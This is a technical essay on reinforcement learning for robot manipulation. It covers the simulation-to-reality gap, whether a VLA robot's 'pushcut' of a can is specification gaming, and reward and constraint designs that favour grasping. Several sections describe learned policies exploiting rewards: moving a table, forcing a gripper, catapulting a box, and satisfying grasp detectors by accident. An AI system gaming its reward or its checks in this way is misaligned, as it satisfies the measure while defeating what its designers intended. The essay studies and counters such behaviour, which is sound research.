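OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) noted that even a carefully calibrated simulation was a rough approximation, partly because it treated soft contacts as rigid, and that a policy trained in it was unlikely to work well on a real hand. *DeXtreme* (2022) trained a hand to turn a cube to one requested position after another, and described randomising friction, damping and stiffness in simulation as crucial to making this work on a real hand. When people chose the ranges for randomisation, the hand reached about 35 positions in a row in simulation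 and about 15 in reality. Adjusting the ranges automatically during training improved the results, but the real hand still did worse than the simulated one.

The researchers also replayed the real hand's recorded positions in the simulator, but the hand and the cube sometimes overlapped, so they couldn't easily use the recordings to find the right physical settings for the cube. Small errors in estimating positions can look like errors in the contact model, which makes it harder to choose sensible ranges for those settings.

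Tang and colleagues avoided randomisation because it can take substantial time and effort and may make a policy less precise. Inserting a peg with half a millimetre to spare requires an exact movement, but a policy trained on many different kinds of physics tends to learn one that works tolerably in all of them. They already had good measurements of their robot, so they corrected the simulator instead, for example by removing friction and damping that had no physical basis.

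*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) relies less on the simulator. One policy first learns the finger motions for turning nuts and screwdrivers in simulation, using a simplified object. A person then uses those motions to operate the real robot, and a second policy learns from the recordings, which include touch. The final policy therefore learns about contact from real objects, but someone must spend time collecting the data.

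## When using the environment is a fault and when it is a skill

A simulated robot learned from demonstrations to move a can beside a pot. In every demonstration, the gripper grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After further training by reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can instead. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports this as a discovery and names it "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut.

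This is the hardest of the documented cases to classify. The robot put the can where the task required, by a method people routinely use. It didn't move the furniture, and nothing suggests it exploited an error in the simulator.

### How the robot came to push the can

The robot's controller is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Li and colleagues started with a model called OpenVLA-OFT and first trained it to imitate demonstrations. They then trained it in RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

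During practice, the model tries each scene eight times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

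If the robot grasped the can in one successful attempt and pushed it in the other, both attempts count as +1.73. Li and colleagues note this and say the equal rewards let the robot find a method nobody had shown it.

Pushing can still replace grasping if it succeeds more often. In a hypothetical example, a robot tries to grasp the can in 95% of its attempts and succeeds in 10% of those, while it pushes the can in the other 5% and succeeds in half of those. Pushes then make up 5% of the attempts but 21% of the successes. Each round of training makes pushing more common, unless grasping improves fast enough to catch up.

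The first pushes may have been failed grasps. After imitating 100 demonstrations, the robot completed the can task only 9.4% of the time, and a gripper that misses a can often knocks it sideways. Li and colleagues don't describe how the pushing began, but another of their results fits this explanation. A model that had imitated no demonstrations of the task never succeeded, before or after reinforcement learning. So this robot didn't discover pushing from scratch. The demonstrations of grasping probably taught it to move its hand to the can, which pushing also requires.

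Li and colleagues also chose settings that encourage exploration. They made the model's choice of actions more random and let each training update raise the probability of an unusual action by more. They left out a common penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, partly because it might discourage new behaviour. The ICLR version of *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without this penalty on a different set of tasks, where leaving it out slightly improved performance. It doesn't report whether the robot would still have pushed the can with the penalty.

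They describe pushing as more efficient than grasping, but give no times for either method. The can task takes 151 steps on average, and the reward doesn't depend on speed as long as the robot finishes before the time limit. The training formula could still slightly favour a quick push, because it averages over the actions in each attempt. Each action in a successful 75-step attempt therefore has twice the weight of one in a successful 150-step attempt.

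### How much did pushing contribute?

Li and colleagues measured success on five tasks before and after reinforcement learning, starting from models trained by imitation on either 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per task. The second column below is a judgement based on what each task involves.

| Task | Could a push do it? | After 100 demonstrations | After 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can beside a pot | yes | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
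| Place an object to the left of another | yes | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place an object to the right of another | yes | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |
| Put a phone on a stand | probably not | 10.1% → 18.8% | 17.1% → 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | probably not | 1.2% → 4.3% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

The robot also learned to push when placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues show one image sequence of pushing for the can task and one for placing an object to the right of another, but they don't report how often the robot pushed in any task or how many of its successes came from pushing. The 42-point improvement on the can task could therefore have come mostly from pushing, mostly from better grasping, or from both.

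Comparing the tasks weakly suggests that pushing helps most when the robot is still bad at grasping. With 100 demonstrations, the three tasks that allow pushing improved by an average of 26 percentage points, and the other two by 6. With 1,000 demonstrations, the average gains were 17 and 31 points, respectively. However, five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the tasks differ in other ways. In the bottle task, for instance, the robot had little to learn from because, at a success rate of 1.2%, only about one in eleven groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

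Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains without pushing. In the same benchmark, success at lifting a pot with both arms rose from 10.1% to 64.1%. So a large improvement on the can task doesn't show that pushing caused it.

Li and colleagues also did not test the pushes on a physical robot. They did run simulation-trained policies on two real arms, with 50 trials per task, and average success rose from 17.5% before reinforcement learning to 38.5% after it. Their results covered stacking bowls, placing a cup, picking up a bottle and clicking a bell. They had not reported pushing in any of these tasks.

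Pushing also may not have been new to the model. The demonstrations of these tasks contained no pushes, but developers first train models like this one on large collections of robot recordings, which may well include some. Reinforcement learning may have revived a movement that the model had already seen in other settings.

### Was the robot told to grasp?

If the robot was told to pick up the can, pushing it didn't follow the instruction, even if the push worked well, but pushing was fine if the robot was only told to move the can.

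RoboTwin's task descriptions favour the first reading. According to a copy in Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a quick-start guide to the simulator, the can task is to "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot". The robot must grasp the can, move it upward and place it near the pot. In the tasks that place one object beside another, the robot must also grasp the object, then place it 13 cm to the left or right of the target.

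But these descriptions may not be what the robot received. Several explain which programming commands to use, so they were probably meant mainly to help someone write the scripts that generate demonstrations. The instructions for the robot itself vary in wording. RoboTwin's developers had a language model write 60 templates for each task, and suggested verbs such as "grab", "slide" and "place". Whether the robot has permission to push a can therefore depends on whether it was told to slide it or grab it.

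In *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025), another group's instruction for the same task is to move the can to the left side of the pot, with no mention of grasping. The same evaluation does use "grasp" in its instructions for some other tasks, such as arranging blocks by size.

Even a clear instruction to grasp might not have prevented the pushing. The robot received a reward of 1 for completing the task however the instruction was worded, so it lost no reward by ignoring the verb. If the instructions did vary between "grab" and "slide", training on this reward would have taught the robot to treat the two verbs as equivalent.

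A later study, *Beyond Imitation* (2026), rewards grasping directly. In its pick-and-place task, the robot receives a reward of 0.2 at the moment of a successful grasp and 1 for a successful placement. A robot that grasps and places the object receives 1.2, while one that only pushes it into place receives 1, if the placement check accepts a push. The description doesn't present the 0.2 as a way to discourage pushing, and it may be there only to make the task easier to learn. In another of the study's tasks, pushing a cube is the intended method, and the reward guides the robot's hand to a position behind the cube.

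### Pushes and walls that researchers want

Many researchers have deliberately trained robots to push objects or use their surroundings. *Nonprehensile manipulation* means moving an object without grasping it, for example by pushing, sliding or tipping it. *Extrinsic dexterity* means deliberately using walls, table edges, gravity or friction to help handle an object. A person who slides a coin to the edge of a table to pick it up is doing both.

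In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to clear objects from a table. When objects are too close together for the fingers to fit between them, a push can make room. One neural network estimated the value of pushing at each point in an image of the table, another did the same for grasping, and the robot carried out the action with the highest estimate. In simulated tests with tightly packed objects, it cleared the table about twice as often as a version that could only grasp.

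Its reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0.5 for a push that noticeably changed the scene. The discount factor was also 0.5, so pushing forever would earn 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. A single immediate grasp would earn as much, and a series of successful grasps would earn more. Pushing was therefore worthwhile mainly when it led to grasps.

In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (Zhou and Held, 2022), a robot with a simple two-fingered gripper had to pick up objects from a bin when it couldn't reach the required grasp. For example, the gripper could hold a wide, flat box by its thin side, but the floor of the bin blocked the lower finger. The robot learned to push the object against the wall of the bin, tip it up and then grasp it, although nothing in the reward referred to the wall. The policy had trained only in simulation, yet it succeeded in 78% of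 trials on a physical robot, with objects that varied in size, density, shape and surface friction.

*Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity* (2025) extended this approach to a robot hand. The learned policies moved wide objects to the edge of a table, where the fingers could reach underneath, or to a wall that helped the hand grip them. The policies worked on a physical robot without further training.

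A robot can also push an object to find out where it is. In *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025), a robot searches for an object buried in loose grains. At each step it chooses either a push, with a direction and a rotation, or a grasp. An attempt ends when the robot tries to grasp or runs out of steps. Pushing gives the robot more information about the object's position and can move the object to a place where it is easier to grasp. The robot learns when to push, because the researchers expected a fixed, programmed routine to work poorly with very noisy touch readings.

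In all four of these projects, the robot pushes an object so that it can grasp it, whereas the robot in the can task pushed instead of grasping. That difference explains why nobody would call the wall-assisted grasp a shortcut, but pushing instead of grasping isn't a fault in itself, since some tasks, such as FetchSlide, don't call for a grasp.

Some researchers look for shortcuts on purpose. *SLAP* (2025) starts with engineer-defined skills, such as picking and placing, and a planner that combines them. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for movements that lead directly from one stage of a plan to a later one. In simulation, the robot learned to slap or wipe objects out of the way instead of picking them up one by one. Because the aim was a shorter plan, these movements counted as successes.

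A designer who requires a grasp also has to decide how strictly to define one, because much can depend on the definition. In the same project, the comparison robots, which learned the whole task by reinforcement learning alone, succeeded every time when the researchers loosened the threshold for grasping.

### Four tests for an unexpected method

An unexpected method may be a fault for one purpose and a skill for another. Four questions help to separate the two:

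1. Did the instruction require a particular method?
2. Does the method work on a physical robot?
3. Does it disturb or damage anything else?
4. Does it still work when the scene changes?

The instruction matters because a person may have reasons for specifying a method. Someone who asks a robot to lift a can might want to avoid scratching the table. If the person asked for a lift and the robot earned its reward by pushing, this is specification gaming, even if the result is useful. But a person can also name a method only because they didn't think of another, so it's worth asking whether they would object to a different one. The demonstrations don't settle this, because a thousand recordings of grasping may mean that grasping is required, or only that whoever wrote the script chose one method and kept to it.

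Testing on a physical robot matters most for methods that depend on contact. A simulated push could fail in reality for ordinary reasons. Consider a can 12 cm tall and 6.6 cm wide that a finger pushes slowly from the side. It tips over instead of sliding if the finger is higher than

h = r / μ

where r is the can's radius and μ is the friction coefficient between the can and the table. With a coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 8.3 cm, so a push at the middle of the can works. With a coefficient of 0.6, the limit falls to 5.5 cm, and the same push knocks the can over. A grasp that lifts the can avoids this problem.

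A success check usually covers only the object that the robot is supposed to move, so it can easily miss disturbance to other objects. RoboTwin's varied scenes include clutter, and a robot that pushes a can may shove other things aside, whereas one that lifts the can may pass over them. Li and colleagues report only whether the task succeeded. A gripper can also crush or drop things, so a fair comparison would record how far every other object moved and how hard the robot pressed, for both pushing and grasping.

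Changing the scene shows whether the robot has learned a general skill or a trick that fits one arrangement. No method works everywhere, so the relevant changes are those the robot is likely to meet in use. Ideally, the robot changes its method when the scene requires it, as the arm in the wall experiment partly did with its throws and punches.

The table applies these questions to five cases.

| Case | Did the instruction require a method? | Does it work on hardware? | Does it disturb or damage anything else? | Does it survive changes in the scene? |
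|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed can | unclear, since versions of the task differ | untested | not measured | partly, but the results combine pushes and grasps |
| Moved table | not in writing, though the designers meant the arm to push the block | possibly, with a light table | yes, everything on the table moves | no, it fails if the table is fixed or too heavy |
| Forced gripper | no, but the experimenters had tried to rule out grasping | not reported | it could strain the fingers | only if an impact can open the gripper |
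| Catapulted box | no | untested | it could damage the box or the table | it works at many distances but may depend on the contact settings |
| Wall-assisted grasp | only that the robot end with a particular grasp | yes, in 78% of trials | it presses the object against the wall | yes for many objects, but it needs a wall |

The wall-assisted grasp is the clearest example of a skill. Its main drawback is that it puts pressure on the object, which would be fine for a cardboard box but not for a cake. Moving the table is the clearest example of a fault, because the robot disturbs everything on the table to move one block. Someone might still accept it if nothing else were on the table and the target were fixed in the room.

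Forcing the gripper is harder to judge because its value depends on why the gripper wasn't working. If the experimenters wanted to know how well the arm could push, a forced grasp spoiled the experiment. If the gripper's motor had failed during a job, the same trick would be a clever recovery, provided it didn't break the fingers. The movement is the same in both cases, so measuring the movement alone can't show whether it was a fault.

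Nobody had told the arm how to get the box over the wall, so catapulting it broke no instruction. Whether the launch is a fault or a skill depends mainly on whether it works on a real robot, which was not tested. If it does, it is a risky but genuine way to deliver a sturdy box, but if it works only because of the simulator's contact settings, it is useless outside the simulator.

The pushed can falls between these cases. The reward permitted the push, and the instruction may have too. The scenes varied in clutter, lighting, background and table height, and after 1,000 demonstrations the robot succeeded in 61.2% of the test scenes. This is some evidence that its overall behaviour copes with change, but the success rate of the pushes alone is unknown. Friction, which determines whether a pushed can slides or tips, isn't among the variations Li and colleagues list. It seems fair to call the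 push a legitimate solution to the simulated task, but it hasn't yet been shown to be a skill that works in a real kitchen.

### Is the outcome enough?

Some would say these questions are unnecessary because only the outcome matters. Someone who wanted the can beside the pot and finds it there has little reason to complain about how it got there. On this view, demonstrations help a robot get started, and the robot should be free to abandon them when it finds a better method.

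There is a good argument for leaving the method open. Designers don't know every useful method, and rules about method can exclude the best one. If Zhou and Held had penalised contact between the object and the wall, their robot might never have learned to grasp the flat box. Li and colleagues similarly argue that their reward, which depends only on completing the task, doesn't restrict the robot's search and can be used for many tasks without being redesigned for each.

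Someone who judges by outcomes can also accept most of the concerns about pushing. If they consider every outcome, they will count a spilled drink, a scratched table or a broken glass against a careless push, without needing a rule about grasping. The same applies to the hardware question, since failing on a real robot is a bad outcome.

In practice, judging a robot by outcome means judging it by what the success check measures, and no check used in training covers every outcome. If the check covers only the can's final position, a robot that knocks over a glass on the way gets the same reward as one that doesn't. Knowing the robot's method helps evaluators find what the check missed. If they know that the robot pushes the can, they have a reason to look at the other objects on the table.

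The method also helps predict outcomes that nobody has observed. Suppose one robot pushes the can and another grasps it, and both succeed in 60% of test scenes. Nobody could tell from these scores how the robots would differ in new scenes. If someone puts a thick mat under the pot, the pushing robot will probably push the can into the edge of the mat and fail, while the grasping robot can lift the can over it. If the can is wet and slippery, the pushing robot may do better.

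*PerturBot* (2026) makes a related argument about what VLAs perceive. A policy's success rate can rise either because it uses the relevant evidence better or because it relies on a shortcut more consistently. The study therefore measures reliance on shortcuts separately, by checking both that the robot's action changes when something relevant to the task changes and that it stays the same when something irrelevant does. A similar check would work for pushing. An experimenter could raise the can's target by a few centimetres and see whether the robot starts to lift the can.

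Abandoning the grasp can also cause failures that appear only in later tasks. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task in the table of success rates, so a robot could stop grasping the can without losing any skill that task required. A household robot would use the same policy for many jobs. Baidu's copy of the RoboTwin task list also includes putting a can in a basket, and a robot that had learned only to push cans would fail at that.

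## Constraints and penalties that favour the intended method

If a designer requires an arm to grasp a block instead of pushing it, training has to make grasping either the method with the highest reward or the only one that works. Anchoring the table and penalising overlap remove particular shortcuts, while the remedies below affect the choice between grasping and other ways of moving the block.

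Designers can write the whole method into the reward, but this takes many terms. For stacking blocks, OpenAI listed terms for the arm's closeness to the block, the direction of its approach, whether the block has left the table, and the block's distance from its goal, among others. Most remedies add only one or two such terms, or change the task instead of the reward.

The best evidence that a remedy works is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system and keeps the rest. If an arm pushes without the remedy and grasps with it, the remedy is responsible. A robot that behaves well after training with a penalty is weaker evidence, because it might have behaved just as well without it.

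### Moving the target into the air

An arm can't slide a block to a target 20 cm above the table, so raising the target makes pushing fail. Andrychowicz and colleagues also started half of their pick-and-place attempts with the box already in the gripper. This lets the arm learn what it can do with a held box before it can pick one up, but it would not stop the arm from pushing boxes to targets on the table in the other attempts.

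The mix of raised targets and targets on the table that Plappert and colleagues used instead made grasping learnable, but it doesn't make grasping the best method for every target, because the policy can choose its method to suit the target. In the invented comparison of a grasp and a push, the push returns −18.5 on average and a grasp that never fails returns −30. For a raised target, the push always fails and returns −50. If half of the targets are raised, the average returns are:

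| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always push | −34.25 |
| Always grasp | −30 |
| Push to targets on the table, grasp for raised ones | −24.25 |

Even an arm that can grasp perfectly does best by pushing whenever a push can work. Plappert and colleagues report how often their arm succeeded at pick-and-place, but not which method it used when the target was on the table.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that hindsight experience replay learned faster when the target varied between attempts, and they recommended varying it even for people who need only one target. A designer who only needs blocks delivered to the table could follow this advice by adding raised targets during training, but the arm might still push blocks across the table once it was in use. The designer could prevent this by requiring the arm to bring the block to a raised point before setting it down.

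ManiSkill's cube-picking task nearly rules out pushing by placing targets at random heights. According to *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the target is up to 30 cm above the cube's resting height, with a tolerance of 2.5 cm. A cube that stays on the table can therefore reach at most about one target in twelve.

Raising the target doesn't rule out throwing, but requiring the cube to stay there for half a second would. A tossed cube stays within 2.5 cm of a point in the air for at most about 0.2 seconds. Putting an obstacle in the way is less reliable, since the arm that catapulted its box got it over a wall.

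### Paying for progress only while the arm holds the block

A *grasp condition* pays for moving the object only while the robot is holding it. ManiSkill's dense reward for picking up the cube includes one:

reward = near + held + held × progress + placed × still

"Held" is 1 if the gripper is grasping the cube and 0 otherwise, and "placed" is 1 if the cube is within the tolerance. The other three terms lie between 0 and 1. "Near" rises as the gripper approaches the cube, "progress" rises as the cube approaches the target, and "still" rises as the robot slows down. "Progress" is 1 − tanh(5·distance), with the distance in metres.

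Suppose the cube is 10 cm from the target. The reward is about 1 + 1 + 0.54 = 2.54 if the gripper is holding the cube, but about 0.80 if it is pushing the cube from the side, 4 cm from the cube's centre. Pushing the cube closer to the target adds no reward until the cube arrives.

However, the condition no longer applies once the cube is within the tolerance and the robot is nearly still. The program then sets the reward to 5 whether or not the gripper is holding the cube, so pushing the cube to a low target earns as much per step as carrying it there. This may rarely matter, since few targets are that low, but requiring a grasp in the success test would prevent it. The code alone doesn't show what an arm trained without the condition would do.

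ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* makes the difference larger. The reward is at most 2 for reaching towards the cube, but between 4 and 5 while the arm is holding it. The arm must also let go of the cube to stack it, so a later stage of the reward covers the release. The designer has to decide when the reward should stop depending on the grasp. If it stops too early, the arm may throw the object, as the hand in Irpan's story threw its hammer.

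With a sparse reward, the designer can count an attempt as a failure if the block reaches the target without being grasped. In the invented example, the push then returns −50, and any grasp that sometimes succeeds scores higher. The designer has no penalty to tune, but successes become much rarer at the start of training. Hindsight experience replay also helps less, because a block that the arm accidentally pushed to some place no longer counts as a success at reaching it. Starting some attempts with the block in the gripper would make up for part of this loss.

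### A success test that includes the grasp

In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a four-fingered robot hand two-part tasks. The hand first grasps a block, then, while still holding it, pushes or picks up a second block, presses a button, twists a knob or pulls a drawer. An attempt succeeds only if the hand completes the second part and still holds the first block.

Trials on a physical robot show how much this requirement can matter. The robot completed both parts in 34 of 75 trials. In another 27, it completed the second part but lost the block, so a test that ignored the block would have counted 61 successes. The robot was replaying movements that had succeeded in simulation, so the drops were not learned shortcuts, but a training reward with the same omission would have reinforced them.

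Requiring a grasp for success doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn one. Foong and colleagues also trained policies on the whole task at once, with a reward that switched at a fixed time from the grasp to the second part of the task. These policies often attempted the second part without learning a stable grasp, and they never succeeded in three of the five tasks. Training the grasp first and the second part afterwards worked much better.

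### When the program mistakes something else for a grasp

A grasp condition requires a program that can recognise a grasp. In HANDFUL, the block counts as held if it is off the table and every grasping finger is within 7 cm of its centre. The blocks are at most about 3 cm wide, so a finger could pass while 4 cm away from the surface, and a block resting on an open palm could count as held. Foong and colleagues allow grasps that use the palm, so they might accept this, but someone who wanted a firm grip would not.

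Height measurements can also be misleading. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.digital_twins.so100_arm.grasp_cube*, a cube counts as lifted when its centre is 1 mm above its resting height. Tipping a 2.5 cm cube by about five degrees is enough. The success test also requires a grasp and a return to the arm's rest position, so tipping alone fails, but it would pass a test based only on height.

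A physical robot usually has less information than a simulator. According to a comment in the code for the cube-picking task, some people infer a grasp from whether the gripper can close fully. But the fingers will also stop early if they close on a cable or the rim of a tray.

These errors matter more in training than in a one-off test. A detector may be wrong about only one random hand position in a thousand, but if those positions are easier to reach than a real grasp, training will make them more common, and the detector may end up wrong most of the time. Combining several measurements, as Morel and colleagues did, makes the test harder to satisfy by accident.

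### Rewarding particular contacts

A designer can also reward the hand for using particular fingers. When training the first grasp, Foong and colleagues assign one or two fingers to the block and reserve the others for the second part of the task. The reward for the assigned fingers and the palm is

7.5 × average of e^(−20·d)

where d is each one's distance from the block in metres. A fingertip touching the block contributes fully, and one 5 cm away contributes 37% as much. A penalty of up to 1.5 discourages the reserved fingers from pressing on the block.

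The reward depends on closeness, so a hand can earn it by surrounding the block without gripping it, or while pushing it. A separate term, worth up to 40 points, rewards bringing the block to its target, whether or not the hand is holding the block. The hand has to lift the block mainly because the target is in the air.

In an ablation, the researchers assigned all the fingers to both parts of the task. The table gives average success in simulation over five training runs.

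| Second part of the task | Separate fingers | All fingers for both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| Press a button | 77.8% | 44.3% |
| Twist a knob | 61.5% | 49.4% |
| Pull a drawer | 78.9% | 59.0% |
| Pick up a second block | 76.5% | 0% |

This is good evidence that assigning fingers changes how the hand grasps, since a hand that used all its fingers on the first block could not pick up another. It isn't evidence that contact rewards stop a robot from pushing or dragging, because both versions rewarded closeness to the block and the comparison doesn't count the methods the robot used in failed attempts.

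### A penalty for arriving without a grasp

Instead of withholding the reward, a designer can subtract a penalty P whenever the block arrives without a grasp. In the invented example, the push succeeds 90% of the time, so its average return becomes

−18.5 − 0.9·P

The penalty that makes the grasp better depends on how good the arm already is at grasping:

| Grasps that succeed | Average return of grasping | Penalty must exceed |
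|---|---|---|
| 0% | −50 | 35 |
| 30% | −44 | 28.3 |
| 60% | −38 | 21.7 |
| 100% | −30 | 12.8 |

The last figure is higher than the 11.5 given earlier for a penalty on every push, because here the penalty applies only when the push succeeds.

A penalty of 15 favours grasping only if more than 90% of grasps succeed. That would be enough for an expert, but an arm that is still learning would earn more reward by pushing.

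A large penalty could teach the arm to avoid the block before it discovers grasping. With a penalty of 25, a push that arrives at step 40 totals −65, while leaving the block alone totals −50. A push scores better than leaving the block alone only if it arrives before step 25, and an untrained arm's pushes are likely to be slow. An arm that avoids the block would also lose the accidental pushes that seem to help it learn to approach the block.

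### Penalising force and impact

Penalties on force don't require the program to recognise a grasp. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised sudden increases in force. If the force on a fingertip rises by m newtons from one step to the next, the penalty is

m·(1 − a), where a = 1 / (1 + e^(2·(m − 2)))

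The quantity a, the "acceptability" of the impact, is close to 1 for a light touch and close to 0 for a hard blow. The penalty is 0.12 when the force rises by 1 newton, 1 when it rises by 2, and almost 5 when it rises by 5.

The first task gave a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons. Reaching 5 newtons in a single step incurred a penalty larger than that reward. Building up the force by 1 newton per step incurred a total penalty of about 0.6, leaving a net reward of about 0.4, and took only a quarter of a second at 20 steps per second.

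In simulation, a hand trained without the penalty learned to press the block, but hit it hard. With only the penalty added, the hand learned to avoid touching anything, because its first clumsy contacts were penalised long before it pressed hard enough to earn the reward.

Huang and colleagues solved this by adding a curiosity reward based on the penalty. A set of neural networks learned to predict the penalty for each action, and the hand earned extra reward when it made contact and the prediction was wrong. This reward was larger for mild impacts than for severe ones, which encouraged the hand to explore light touches. It then learned the task as quickly as a hand trained without any penalty, and pressed more gently. A more general curiosity reward, based on predicting how the hand and the block would move, did not work because the hand explored interesting poses but made little contact.

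In a harder version, the block "broke" if an impact exceeded 3 newtons, which ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5. A hand trained only on the task reward never learned this version, because it broke the block a few times and then avoided it. So a penalty at the end of the attempt can discourage contact, just as a penalty on force can. Training that combined the impact penalty with curiosity about that penalty succeeded on both tasks, in simulation and on a physical hand.

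The penalty clearly changed how the hand made contact. In tests without a task, curiosity alone led to peak impacts of roughly 5 to 15 newtons, and adding the penalty reduced them to 0 to 5 newtons. But the hand only had to press a block, so the experiments don't show whether an impact penalty would make an arm grasp instead of push.

This penalty would discourage striking but might slightly favour pushing over grasping. The 200-gram cube in the earlier example takes 0.8 newtons to push and 1.2 newtons from each of two fingers to hold. If these forces appear in a single step, the penalty is about 0.07 for the push and 0.40 for the grasp. Striking the cube hard enough to slide it 30 cm takes an average of 30 newtons if the contact lasts a hundredth of a second, and would incur a penalty of about 30.

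Limiting the strength of the robot's motors is simpler, but Huang and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as hammering a nail, need a brief large force. A limit low enough to prevent every hard impact would make those tasks impossible.

Penalties can also fail to produce gentle behaviour, and changing the kind of command the policy gives can work instead. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained an arm to push a wooden box, using 13 different kinds of command. Policies that set the turning force of each joint directly stayed jerky or aggressive near the table despite several added penalties, and the researchers judged them unsafe to test on the real robot. Policies that set the speed of each joint succeeded in 88% to 96% of real pushes.

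### Penalising contact with the table

Contact between the hand and the table is easy to detect in simulation. In ManiSkill's task for a small arm called the SO100, the arm loses 2 points at every step in which a finger touches the table. It can earn at most 2 points for holding the cube and returning to its rest position, so touching the table cancels them. According to the comments in the code, the penalty is there for safety. It doesn't rule out pushing, because a finger can push a cube without touching the table.

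Contact between the block and the table is more informative, because a pushed or dragged block touches the table all the way, while a carried block touches it only at the start and end. In the second part of their pushing task, Foong and colleagues deduct at least 4 points per step if the block that the hand should be holding touches the table. They added this penalty to discourage dropping, but didn't test it separately.

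Even this penalty might not be enough by itself to keep the hand from dropping the block. If it does, it loses about 4 points per step for the contact and at most 7.5 for keeping its fingers close to the block. Bringing the second block to its target earns up to 20 points per step. If the hand could reach the target only by letting go, the reward would favour letting go, even though the attempt would then fail the success test.

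### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

The right penalty changes as the arm learns, so it makes sense to let a program adjust it. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer chooses a limit, and training looks for the highest return that respects it. Let R be the average return, C the share of attempts in which the block arrives without a grasp, and d the largest share that the designer will accept. The usual method trains the policy to maximise

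R − λ·(C − d)

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. It acts as a penalty, and the program updates it repeatedly during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

Here η sets the size of each change. If the arm exceeds the limit, λ rises. If the arm stays below it, λ falls.

In the invented example, suppose the limit is 5%, η is 1, and λ starts at 0. The arm pushes, so C is 0.9 and λ rises by 0.85 at each update. After 26 updates, λ is 22.1, which is enough to make a 60% grasp better than the push. If the arm switches to grasping, C falls to 0 and λ slowly falls. This is harmless as long as the grasp keeps improving, because a better grasp needs a smaller penalty to beat the push. If λ falls too far, the arm starts pushing again and λ rises.

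Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on simulated video game characters. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every weight satisfied it and many also produced good navigation. After they added the lava requirement, only 2 of 49 combinations worked. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found one, but the experiment shows how quickly tuning becomes impractical as requirements are added.

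Adjusting the weights automatically was not enough at first either. With five requirements, the character respected all of them but never learned to reach the goal. An arm could likewise satisfy a constraint against delivering a block without grasping it by leaving the block alone. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the character reach the goal in 99% of attempts. The character then met all six. A character trained without any requirements learned to reach the goal quickly but satisfied none of the original five, so the constraints clearly changed its behaviour. The comparison with fixed penalties is less even, because those runs lasted 3 million steps and the runs with five requirements lasted 10 million.

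The multiplier can also grow out of control. When Roy and colleagues required a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, λ kept rising until training collapsed. A rule that the block must never touch the table would be just as impossible for an arm to satisfy if every attempt starts with the block on the table. Roy and colleagues prevented the collapse by rescaling the weights on the main reward and all the requirements so that they always add up to 1.

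Choosing a limit can be difficult. Huang and colleagues objected that a limit on total force requires knowing in advance how much force the task needs. Roy and colleagues avoid this by limiting how often an event occurs, which is easier to judge. For example, a designer who knows nothing about the return can still require that no more than 5% of blocks arrive without a grasp. This limit still depends on the program recognising a grasp, and it permits a few pushes. None of these experiments involved a robot arm, so they did not test whether the method would work as well for grasping.

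### Keeping a demonstration in the reward

Demonstrations of grasping did not stop the robot in the can task from pushing, because the robot imitated them only before reinforcement learning began. Demonstrations have a more lasting effect if they remain part of the reward.

Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, did this with a single video of a person handling an object. Their software estimates the object's position and rotation in each frame. In simulation, the robot then earns

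r = e^(−α·D)

where α is a constant and D measures how far the object is from where it was at the same moment in the video. To include rotation, D adds up the distances for three points that move with the object.

This is still an object-state reward, but it covers the whole path instead of only the destination. If the person carried a block 10 cm above the table and the robot pushes it along the table beneath that path, each of the three points is 10 cm too low, so D is 0.3 m. With α at 10 per metre, the robot earns 0.05 per step instead of 1. It could still earn the full reward without grasping the block by balancing it on the back of its hand.

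The software also uses the video to choose where the robot's hand starts. It finds the moment when the object begins to move, goes back ten time steps, and fits the robot's hand to the person's hand in that frame. The robot starts its attempts from this pose but can then move differently. Lum and colleagues describe an earlier grasping policy that started with the hand above the object, had no human guidance, and typically settled on a simple grasp from above. This suggests that the starting pose influences the method, although the comparison isn't controlled.

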